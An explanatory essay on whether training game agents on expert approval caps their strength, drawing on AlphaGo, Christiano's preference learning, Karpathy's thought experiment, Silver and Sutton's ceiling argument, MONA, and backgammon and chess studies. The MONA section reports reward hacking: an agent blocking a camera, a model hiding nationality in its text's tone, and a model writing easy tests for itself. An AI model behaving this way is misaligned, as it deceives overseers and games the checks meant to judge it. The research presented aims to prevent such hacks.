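# Does training on expert approval cap an agent near its raters' own skill?

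## What would it mean to train a game agent on expert approval?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes so that its later actions score higher. The designer decides where the number comes from. In chess or Go, it can come from the result of the game, or from people who know the game and say which of the agent's moves they like. The programs that first beat every human at Go learned mostly from results. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely heavily on human judgement because most writing has no final score. People disagree about whether an agent rewarded for pleasing experts can ever become much better than those experts. Board games are a good place to study this question because the experts' judgements can be checked against the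 results.

### Reward from the result

Take Go, in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. The position on the board is the state, and a legal move is an action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: in a position $s$ it gives each legal move $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A beginner's policy spreads its probability over many poor moves, while a master's puts nearly all of it on a few good ones. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number that arrives after a move, and for most moves in a game it can simply be zero. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the goal of training as

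$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The goal is to find the policy whose games yield the most reward on average. $T$ is the number of moves, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less (with $\gamma = 1$ they count in full). The formula has no term for good play, so training makes moves that lead to more reward more likely, whatever the designer has chosen to reward.

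Go programs show how literally an agent follows its reward. The player with more points wins at Go, but programs like DeepMind's AlphaGo earn the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) explains that this is why such programs are known for endgame moves that give up points without changing who wins.

An outcome reward depends only on what happened. AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), is a clear example. It started from random play and learned without anyone judging its moves. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program searches by looking ahead through possible moves and replies 1,600 times, then chooses a move based on the results.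 When the game ends, the winner under the rules of Go gets $z = +1$ and the loser gets $z = -1$. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to those the search produced and reduces the error $(z - v)^2$ between the predicted and actual results. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

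AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a reward of 0 for a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a leading chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program.

### How much better is "much better"?

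Players and programmers usually state playing strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the handbook of the world chess federation, gives this formula as a close approximation to the federation's tables. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5 points per game. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.64, 200 points to about 0.76, and 400 points to about 0.91. So a rater 100 points below the agent would still score about 0.36 points per game against it, while a rater 400 points below would score about one point in eleven games.

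DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 after a longer training run of 40 days, and AlphaGo Master, a sister program trained partly on human data, at 4,858. For a gap of 327 points, the formula predicts a score of 0.87. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a separate 100-game match, played at a slower pace than the games behind the ratings. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding a thousand points to every player wouldn't change any prediction. For the same reason, a rating from DeepMind's internal tournament can't be compared with a human's FIDE rating.

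### Reward from approval

An approval reward depends on how good somebody thinks a move or position is. The people whose judgements train the agent are its raters.

Training on approval differs from imitation, in which a program learns to make the moves that experts make. Silver and colleagues also trained an imitator on records of expert games, using the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero's. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day of training. An agent trained on approval has more freedom than an imitator because it can earn full reward for a move that no expert would have thought of, provided that the experts like the move when they see it. They do not always like such moves, as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol showed.

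The practical obstacle is the raters' time. If an expert needs a minute to compare two Go positions, 100,000 comparisons take nearly 1,700 hours. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, at perhaps 200 moves each, contain about a billion positions. The usual solution is to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, which can then score the agent as often as training requires. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

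In the procedure used by Christiano and colleagues, the agent plays and a rater watches two short clips of its behaviour. The rater picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the pair is dropped from the data. For a board game, the rater could compare two moves or two positions instead. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when marking them.

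Next comes the fitting of the reward model. It gives each item a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the network currently scores move A at 1.5 and move B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the penalty on the network is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training makes a larger adjustment, raising B's score relative to A's. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the raters' choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even on easy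 pairs. This lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points, as Christiano and colleagues point out. But Elo ratings are based on game results, while a reward model's scores are based on raters' opinions. If 90 raters out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap in reward (ignoring random slips) is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, whether A wins the game immediately or is only a little tidier in a way that everyone can see. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero, even if one move wins and the other loses. The gap therefore depends on how reliably raters tell the two moves apart, not on how much the choice affects the result.

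Finally, the agent trains against the reward model as it would against any other reward, usually while raters continue to supply new comparisons. These matter because an improving agent reaches situations that no rater has yet judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, their agent for Pong, a simple tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

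### Karpathy's version of AlphaGo

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI that year, asked how AlphaGo would have turned out if it had been trained on human approval. The title of his post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, refers to "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the usual name for approval training in language models. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes his thought experiment. People choose which of two Go boards they prefer, about 100,000 such comparisons train a reward model, and the agent learns to reach boards that the model scores highly. Karpathy expected the result to be far weaker than the real AlphaGo.

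Karpathy had two reasons. First, the raters' impressions may be wrong, since a board can look good without leading to a win. He held that the reward models used for language models have the same defect. In the excerpt that Simon Willison published on his blog, he calls such a model "just a vibe check" and its target "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans". Second, and much worse in his view, the agent would learn to game the reward model by finding strange boards that are unlike any the raters had judged but happen to score very highly.

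These two faults have different implications for a cap. Misleading impressions come from the raters, so an agent that reproduced their taste perfectly would inherit every mistake in it, which would tend to leave it near their level. Gaming exploits errors in the network that copies the raters. It would remain a danger even if every rater were a perfect player, because 100,000 comparisons leave nearly all of Go unjudged, and it could make the agent far weaker than its raters. So if someone ran Karpathy's experiment and got a weak player, that alone would not show that human judgement was the limit.

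Karpathy didn't run this experiment. His argument is an informed guess about unspecified "human labelers", whose skill at Go presumably matters a great deal. In the same post, he calls approval training a net benefit for language models, mainly because picking the best of several answers is often easier than writing a good one.

Karpathy wrote in the post that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning on real rewards for language models in an open domain at scale. That claim is now dated. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes a newer training stage that rewards a language model for answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Summaries and jokes still lack anything like a final score.

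### What exactly does the rater approve?

Karpathy's raters judge boards, but they could have judged something else, and the choice changes how much the agent can learn from them. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, sorts expert preferences into those about actions, states and trajectories. In a game, these are moves, positions and lines of play.

Suppose a chess agent gives up its queen, the most powerful piece, for an attack that delivers checkmate twelve moves later, and its rater is a strong player who cannot calculate that far ahead.

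If the rater judges single moves, they compare the sacrifice with a sensible alternative in the same position and prefer the alternative, so the agent gets less reward for the best move than for an ordinary one. To judge a move before its consequences appear, the rater has to foresee them, which is much the same work as choosing a move in their own games. A cap near the raters' own level is most plausible under this kind of approval.

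The judge can also be a program. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) trains a language model to play Go by rewarding moves that KataGo, a very strong Go program, ranks highly. *VAM* (2026) does something similar in chess. Stockfish estimates the chances of a win and a draw after each move, and the model's reward is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Both are approval rewards in form, because the model is rewarded before the game ends. If they impose a limit, it would probably be near the level of KataGo or Stockfish, well above any human. Having a judge score moves one at a time does not by itself cap an agent's skill.

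Judging positions gives the agent more room to surpass the rater. Right after a queen sacrifice, the rater sees a missing queen and disapproves. Eight moves later, with the enemy king exposed, the same rater may recognize a winning attack they would not have known how to create. An agent rewarded for reaching such positions can work out on its own how to get there. Its limit then depends on how early the rater can tell a winning position from a losing one.

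Judging is easiest when the rater sees a whole line of play and its result. A rater who sees a queen sacrifice lead to checkmate can approve it without having foreseen the mate. Christiano and colleagues took a small step in this direction by showing raters clips of one or two seconds. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned far more per comparison from these clips than from single frames. If the clips ran to the end of the game and the rater always preferred the win, the approval reward would rank games just as an outcome reward would.

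Whether training on approval caps an agent therefore depends less on the form of the data than on how much of the consequences the judge has seen, or can foresee, when giving approval. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived preferences from rollouts, which means playing on from a position to see what results follow. The resulting data looks like an expert's ranking of moves, but it is based on outcomes.

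## What exactly does the ceiling argument claim?

The best-known argument for a cap depends on when the judge gives approval. It comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay that David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote as a chapter for an MIT Press book. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They use "prejudgement" to mean approval that an expert gives without seeing an action's consequences. The expert decides whether the agent's action was good, or picks the best of several. Their examples include an expert who judges a health assistant's advice or a scientific agent's proposed experiment. In chess, the equivalent would be a rater who marks a move without seeing the rest of the game.

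Silver and Sutton write that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover better strategies if the rater underappreciates them. They argue that an agent needs rewards from its environment, which they call grounded, to go far beyond what people know. A health assistant could earn reward for a lower resting heart rate, and a language tutor for its pupil's exam results. The result of a chess game is an unusually clear grounded reward.

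They cite no experiment in which approval training hit a ceiling. Their evidence is that programs with grounded rewards went beyond what people had taught them. AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, software that checks each step. These programs show that grounded rewards can take an agent beyond human knowledge, but they don't show that approval can't. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on the argument's premises.

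Silver and Sutton have both since started companies based on the wider view. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), he has argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to create AI that surpasses human knowledge. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, which rustj summarises in *The Shape of the Ask*, he repeated that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. These statements concern human data in general and add no new argument about approval. Other researchers disagree with the wider view, and The Decoder reports that many at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

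### The premises

Applied to a game, the argument that approval caps an agent near its raters' own skill has four premises:

1. Training pushes the agent only toward moves that the judge scores highly.
2. The judge ranks some of the best moves below worse ones.
3. Raters' errors follow the limits of their own play, so they fail to appreciate the same moves that they would fail to find.
4. Nothing else in training corrects these errors.

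Silver and Sutton don't state the premise about raters' own play, but the conclusion is much weaker without it. If the judge misranks some of the best moves, the agent will fall short of perfect play. But perfect play is far above any human's level, so an agent could fall well short of it and still beat its raters easily.

If a rater underappreciates a good move, the agent misses it only when the rater scores a worse move above it. Suppose the rater scores every move 0.2 too low. The order of the moves doesn't change, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring move loses nothing. Even if the rater scores only a brilliant move too low, the agent will still pick it as long as it scores higher than the alternatives.

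The usual replies to the argument dispute different premises. If checking a move is easier than finding it, raters can recognize the merit of moves they would never have played, and the limits of their own play no longer determine their errors in judging. Pooling many raters makes the ranking more accurate because random errors cancel out, although errors that most raters share remain. Tools can also improve the ranking by helping each rater see more. Search adds an outside correction without changing the judge. A program that looks ahead can apply the judge to positions several moves later, where the consequences are often clearer, and can use the rules to detect checkmate.

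None of these replies denies that training follows the judge's score, and Karpathy's worry about gaming depends on that premise too.

Silver and Sutton use the history of science to support the premise that nothing else corrects the errors. An agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on those of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on those of 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and an agent that can't do so becomes what they call "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

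This example is about copying human reasoning, but it also applies to approval, since judges who believed in spirits would probably have marked Newton down. The example also suggests how the premise could fail. People did change their minds when they saw results, and raters who follow an agent's games to the end could do the same and mark differently next time. But an agent trained to avoid the moves its raters dislike soon stops playing them, so the raters see few games in which such a move succeeds.

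### Three moves and two caps

An invented chess example shows what the premises do and don't imply. A position offers three sensible moves: a safe retreat, a pawn push and a rook sacrifice. The rater is a good player who slightly overrates the retreat and badly underrates the sacrifice.

| Move | True chance of winning | Rater's score | How often the rater plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe retreat | 0.50 | 0.55 | 60% |
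| Pawn push | 0.55 | 0.58 | 40% |
| Rook sacrifice | 0.60 | 0.48 | Never |

The rater thinks the pawn push is the best of the three, yet usually plays the retreat. This is because the push occurs to them in only four games out of ten. Playing alone, they have an average winning chance of

$$0.4 \times 0.55 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.52$$

Suppose we train an agent on this rater's approval, the reward model copies the rater exactly, and training works perfectly. The agent tries all three moves and learns to play the push every time because that move earns the highest score. Its winning chance is 0.55, so it has become better than its rater.

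An agent trained on results also tries all three moves. It wins most often with the sacrifice, so it learns to play that and reaches a winning chance of 0.60. No amount of training will get the approval-trained agent to 0.60, because each sacrifice earns it less approval than a push. If draws are ignored and the players differ in nothing else, winning chances of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 correspond under the Elo formula to leads of about 14, 35 and 70 points over the same opponent.

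"Approval caps the agent at the rater's level" can therefore mean two things. A cap at the rater's playing skill, meaning how good the moves are that they find unaided, would hold the agent to 0.52. A cap at the rater's recognition skill, meaning how well they rank moves that someone puts in front of them, would hold it to 0.55. Write $q(a)$ for the true winning chance of a move $a$, $j(a)$ for the rater's score, and $p(a)$ for the probability that the rater plays the move. Then, for this position,

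$$\text{playing skill} = \sum_a p(a)\,q(a) \qquad\qquad \text{recognition skill} = q(\hat a), \quad \hat a = \arg\max_a j(a)$$

where $\hat a$ is the move that the rater scores highest. The perfectly trained agent plays $\hat a$, so its strength equals the rater's recognition skill. The probabilities $p(a)$ don't affect it at all. If the rater noticed the push only once in a hundred games, the rater would be weaker and the agent would be exactly as strong as before.

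What the agent loses depends on the size of the rater's errors. Suppose no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and let $a^*$ be the truly best move. Then

$$q(a^*) \;\le\; j(a^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; j(\hat a) + \varepsilon \;\le\; q(\hat a) + 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score, and the outer steps hold because no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore gives up at most $2\varepsilon$ in winning chance on this decision. In the example, the rater's largest error is underrating the sacrifice by 0.12, so the agent could lose up to 0.24, though it loses 0.05. A game contains dozens of decisions, so small losses can add up to a large difference in strength.

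Silver and Sutton's remark about underappreciated strategies supports a cap at the raters' skill at recognizing good strategies. Later in the same essay they make a stronger claim, that training centred on human data has imposed a ceiling and "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". If nobody had ever played or considered the pawn push in this position, but every expert liked it on sight, an agent trained on their approval would find the push and teach the experts something new. This is consistent with the argument about underappreciated strategies, so that argument can't establish the stronger claim.

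The two caps coincide if raters can recognise a good move only when they would have found it themselves. In the example, a rater who always noticed the push would score 0.55 alone, and the agent would score no higher. How far approval can lift an agent above its raters therefore depends partly on how much better people are at recognising good moves than at finding them.

Recognition skill can also be lower than playing skill. Suppose the position allows a flashy check with a true winning chance of 0.30. The rater would never think of it, but would score it 0.65 on seeing it. The approval-trained agent now plays the check every time and wins 30% of its games, while the rater still wins 52%. Raters are partly protected from their own bad judgement because many tempting mistakes never occur to them, but an agent that tries everything lacks this protection.

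### Judging the cake after eating it

Silver and Sutton count some human judgements as grounded rewards, such as a person's report that a cake was tasty, that exercise was tiring or that a headache hurt. An expert who has only read the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. If the expert distrusts an odd ingredient that people turn out to love, an agent trained on the expert's approval will learn to leave it out. An agent trained on the reports of people who eat the cake can learn to use the ingredient, even if those people couldn't have written or understood the recipe.

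A rater who judges a chess move after seeing how the game went is like someone who judges a cake after eating it. But the rater must have seen the consequences that matter. A patient can report today that a painkiller worked without knowing that it will cause liver damage in ten years. Similarly, a rater who has seen the next four chess moves may not know that they will lead to a lost endgame.

Whether a signal counts as grounded also depends on the goal. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of possible grounded signals. Likes directly measure success if the goal is to make a popular video. But if the goal is to win a chess game, fans who click "like" on a move mid-game are prejudging the move.

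Silver and Sutton also suggest a way for people to steer an agent without scoring each action. For example, a user might ask an assistant to improve their fitness. A neural network turns this request into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction adjusts how the network combines them. The user's approval then determines which measurements count, but the assistant can look for any plan that improves them, so the user's ignorance of exercise science need not cap how good the plan is.

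### MONA and the price of foreseeable plans

Some safety researchers would accept a cap on purpose. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose training agents to follow only plans that an overseer can foresee to be good. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. They focus on hacks spread over several steps, which an overseer may be unable to detect.

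MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards of later steps, but a MONA agent learns from the reward for the current step alone:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, such as the reward for delivering checkmate on this move, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Training gives the agent no reason to plan further ahead than the overseer does. To keep it that way, Farquhar and colleagues say the approval should not depend on what happened after the action, which makes the approval prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense.

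A MONA agent won't learn harmful strategies that its overseer can't understand, but the MONA authors acknowledge that it also won't learn excellent ones the overseer can't understand. "Almost by definition", they write, it will achieve less reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37. Top players first thought it was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant, so a MONA agent would find such a move "difficult, if not impossible" to learn. This is the authors' judgement, as they did not train a Go or chess agent.

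They nevertheless maintain that MONA can produce superhuman agents, and they prove a result that bears directly on the cap. Let $\pi$ be an expert's way of playing and $V_\pi(s)$ the expert's true chance of winning from position $s$. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the chance of winning if the agent makes move $a$ and the expert then plays the rest of the game. Suppose the overseer's approval makes the total reward for each move equal to $Q_\pi(s,a)$. The agent picks the move with the highest value, and the best of several options is never worse than their average:

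$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a) = V_\pi(s)$$

This covers a single move. By a standard theorem, an agent that chooses every move this way plays at least as well as the expert and possibly better.

In the three-move example, suppose the sacrifice wins 60% of the time for a player who can follow it up, but only 45% of the time if the expert plays on. The values for the retreat and the push stay at 0.50 and 0.55. The agent still rejects the sacrifice and chooses the push, which gives it a winning chance of at least 0.55, against the expert's 0.52. The expert has not misjudged anything, but could not have carried out the attack.

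The guarantee depends on approval matching the expert's true chances of success, which real raters misjudge. Farquhar and colleagues also show that if approval instead matches the true chances under perfect play, the agent plays perfectly. Any cap therefore comes from the judge's errors and from whose later play the judge assumes.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to give approval. At the cautious end, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action only if it would help them do so. The researchers think this is probably too restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action is if the agent itself carries on, since evaluating a plan is easier than producing and executing one. The agent is then limited less by what the overseer could do and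 more by what the overseer can recognise as useful. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish in the real environment and bases approval on the result. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the protection against reward hacking is lost.

In one experiment, researchers varied the accuracy of the approval used to train an agent. The agent had to push one block into a hole in a small grid world, but it could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one block and then pushing both in. The researchers computed accurate approval from a policy that behaved as intended, then added random noise to it. An agent that looked one step ahead did the task more reliably when the approval was more accurate. With noisier approval, it had to look further ahead to perform well, and agents that looked further ahead were more likely to learn the camera trick.

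Their other experiments show that some of the lost reward was not worth having. In one, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, which raised its score above what was possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model scored close to that limit. In a coding task where the model wrote its own tests, ordinary training produced easy tests and a high measured reward, but the MONA model's programs did better on tests that neither model had seen.

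In both tasks, the measured reward differed from what the designers wanted, so an agent that earned less reward could be the better agent. In chess, a win under the rules is exactly what the designer wants, so an agent that passes up a winning sacrifice because its overseer can't see the point has played a worse move.

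## What happened when programs were trained on expert judgements?

Researchers have trained board-game programs on expert judgements since the 1980s. Most of them worked on the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores a position without looking ahead. They fitted it to judgements that experts had already made. The program then played whichever move led to the highest-scoring position, sometimes after a search. This is close to what the perfectly trained agent does in the three-move example. The one large difference is that no expert ever judged the program's own play.

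### Learning backgammon from one player

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start, and a row of occupied points can block enemy checkers.

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, first trained a neural network on numerical scores for single moves. He explains in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that experts can't easily provide these scores, because they don't think in scores and because scoring every legal move, including all the bad ones, would take far too long. So he switched to comparisons. A roll of the dice typically allows about 20 moves, and he recorded which one the expert played and treated it as better than each of the others. The network took in the positions produced by two of the moves and learned to output 1 if the first was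 better and 0 if the second was.

A network trained to compare positions might rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. Because the numbers have a consistent order, the positions do too. Either half can also serve as an evaluation function. Today's reward models have much the same structure.

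Tesauro was the only rater. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained separate networks for five kinds of position. In the largest and hardest category, the network picked his move in 65% of test positions. The combined program won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. It used Gammontool's evaluation function for pure races. It won about 42% of 400 games against Tesauro.

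By the Elo formula, a score of 42% puts the program about 56 points below its teacher, though luck alone could shift that score by five percentage points either way. The gap is consistent with a cap at the rater's playing skill, but also with incomplete learning. The networks were very simple, with no hidden layer, so each one just added up weighted facts about the board.

Tesauro's data also made a cap more likely than real approval would have. He inferred the expert's preferences from the moves played, so a good move that the expert overlooked counted as a bad one. In the three-move example, the rater plays the retreat in 60% of games and the push in 40%. Comparison training on those games would rank the retreat first, because it wins 60% of its comparisons with the push. The program would then play the retreat every time and have a winning chance of 0.50, below the rater's own 0.52. If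 someone instead showed the rater both moves and asked which was better, the program would learn the push and reach 0.55. Inferring approval from play discards any ability experts have to recognize better moves than the ones they play.

Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. Besides the raw board, it had the extra advantage of hand-crafted features, which are numbers describing things experts care about. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, rates it a strong intermediate player. It won the backgammon title at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

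### The same network with a different teacher

Tesauro then came closest to a controlled test of the question in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. One set of networks learned from experts, and another learned from the results of games against themselves. Both sets received the same description of the raw board, without hand-crafted features.

The self-play networks used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next one. After move $t$, the network outputs $P_t$, its estimate of White's chance of winning. Once the following move gives a new estimate $P_{t+1}$, the network's weights $w$ change by

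$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w P_k$$

Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The difference is positive, so the weights change in the direction that would have made the earlier estimates higher too. The gradient $\nabla_w P_k$ gives that direction for the estimate after move $k$. Tesauro set $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the estimate from three moves earlier counts $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$ times as much as the latest one. The learning rate $\alpha$, which he set to 0.1, keeps each change small. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces $P_{t+1}$. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for final positions first, then those for earlier ones.

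The other networks learned by comparison training from a database of over 15,000 expert-labelled positions. Tesauro tested every network in 10,000-game matches against Gammontool, which makes the results accurate to about one percentage point. The best self-play network won 66.2% and the best expert-trained network 59.4%. When the two played each other 10,000 times, the self-play network won 55% of the games.

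He also gave Neurogammon's features to a larger self-play network and trained it for over 300,000 games. Neurogammon wasn't part of the controlled test, but its score against the same opponent shows how much the features helped.

| Win rate against Gammontool | Raw board only | With hand-crafted features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from experts | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Learned from its own results | 66.2% | 73% |

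Learning from results raised the win rate by about seven or eight percentage points, and the features raised it by about six or seven. For comparison, Tesauro estimates that human beginners win about 40% of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players about 60% and experts about 75%.

The expert-trained network played like an intermediate human, well below the experts whose judgement it was supposed to reproduce, so a ceiling at the experts' level can't explain why it stopped there. The test also didn't equalise the amount of training. The best self-play network learned from 200,000 games, which at 50 to 60 moves per game is at least ten million positions, hundreds of times as many as the experts had labelled.

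Tesauro offers another explanation, based on how the two networks played: a learner that imitates an expert "may get itself into situations that it can't handle". The expert-trained network had learned the experts' style of quiet positional play and blocking. This often led to complicated positions, with both sides walled in, that it couldn't evaluate properly. The self-play network tended towards running and tactical fights, and had learned to handle the positions this produced.

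A move's value depends on who plays the rest of the game, as with the sacrifice in the MONA example. A blocking move that is best for an expert can be a poor choice for a program that can't follow it up.

Both problems come from using a fixed set of old judgements. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, raters keep judging the agent's latest behaviour, so they would see it struggle in blocked positions and could rate those positions lower. Tesauro's test is therefore good evidence that his networks learned more from game results than from a fixed expert database, but much weaker evidence about an agent whose raters watch it play.

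The self-play networks grew into TD-Gammon, which played at close to the level of the world's best players. Version 2.1, which also looked a little way ahead, finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie in a 40-game session. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play some opening rolls. Programs built on expert judgement had played far below this level. Tesauro attributes this partly to a substantial gap between the judgement of the best humans and what programmers had managed to capture of it, by hand or by training. He also mentions the experts' own mistakes, but those become a program's main limit only once it has learned most of what its experts know.

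### What chess annotators leave out

Chess offers a much larger supply of expert judgements. After an important game, a strong player often publishes it with comments and standard symbols. "!!" marks a very good move and "??" a very poor one, while other symbols indicate a slight, moderate or decisive advantage for White. Annotators work without a clock and may consult colleagues, books or computers. They also usually know how the game ended, which can influence their verdicts.

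In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz turned chess annotators' marks on moves into training data. They found 86,767 annotated games in a database of more than five million. Whenever an annotator had marked two moves in the same position differently, they recorded a preference for the move with the better mark, which produced about 190,000 usable preferences. They used these to set the weights in Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program.

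Cuckoo scores a position $p$ by adding up 16 features, such as the difference in material (the total value of each side's pieces) and the safety of the kings:

$$f(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i\,\phi_i(p)$$

Here $\phi_i(p)$ is the value of a feature and $w_i$ its weight. If the annotator prefers position $p$ to position $q$, the weights should satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i\,\bigl(\phi_i(p) - \phi_i(q)\bigr) > 0$$

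A standard learning method looked for weights that satisfied as many of these conditions as possible.

In a tournament, Cuckoo was rated 2,966 Elo points with its original hand-tuned weights and 2,332 with random weights. The versions with weights learned from the annotators were rated roughly 2,520 to 2,640, so the training clearly helped, and they generally got stronger with more data. They were still more than 300 points behind the original, which by the Elo formula means scoring about 0.15 points per game against it.

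Agreement with the annotators, which the training was meant to improve, was about the same for both kinds of weights despite a 300-point difference in strength. The original evaluation function ordered 66.2% of the pairs as the annotators had, and the learned one 65.1%. A program whose evaluation errs on positions that annotators seldom discuss can still agree with them often but play worse.

A larger study, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014), added the symbols that judge positions. It compared positions only within the same game, because annotators may differ in what they call "decisive" or "moderate". Even so, this gave 5.05 million preferences. Annotators often support a verdict with a line of further moves, and attaching the verdict to the position at the end of that line worked best. Position preferences produced much stronger programs than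 move preferences did. This fits the idea that a rater's judgement is more useful once some of the consequences are visible on the board, although there were also far fewer move preferences to learn from.

This time, programs trained on a tenth of the games played about as well as programs trained on all of them, and every version played worse than the hand-tuned original. Wirth and Fürnkranz noticed that the learned weights undervalued material. They suspected that this was because annotators comment only on interesting positions, and not on obvious ones, such as those where a player has lost a queen for nothing.

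The inequality above shows why this omission matters. Suppose an annotator prefers a position with a safe king to one with an exposed king, and material is level in both. The difference in material is zero, so its weight drops out of the sum, and the comparison provides information about king safety but not about the value of a queen. If most comparisons are like this, they provide little basis for giving material a large weight, and adding millions more like them won't change that. The resulting program may give up a piece for a slightly safer king.

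To test their suspicion, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions marked as decisive and removed a random piece, other than a pawn or king, from the losing side. They labelled each new position as even worse for that side, which added about 3.4 million artificial preferences. The programs became stronger at every size of training set, but they were still weaker than the program with its original weights.

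The annotators knew what a queen is worth, but nobody had asked them, so this part of the shortfall did not come from the limits of their judgement. In approval training, a rater would see the agent throw away a queen and could object at once.

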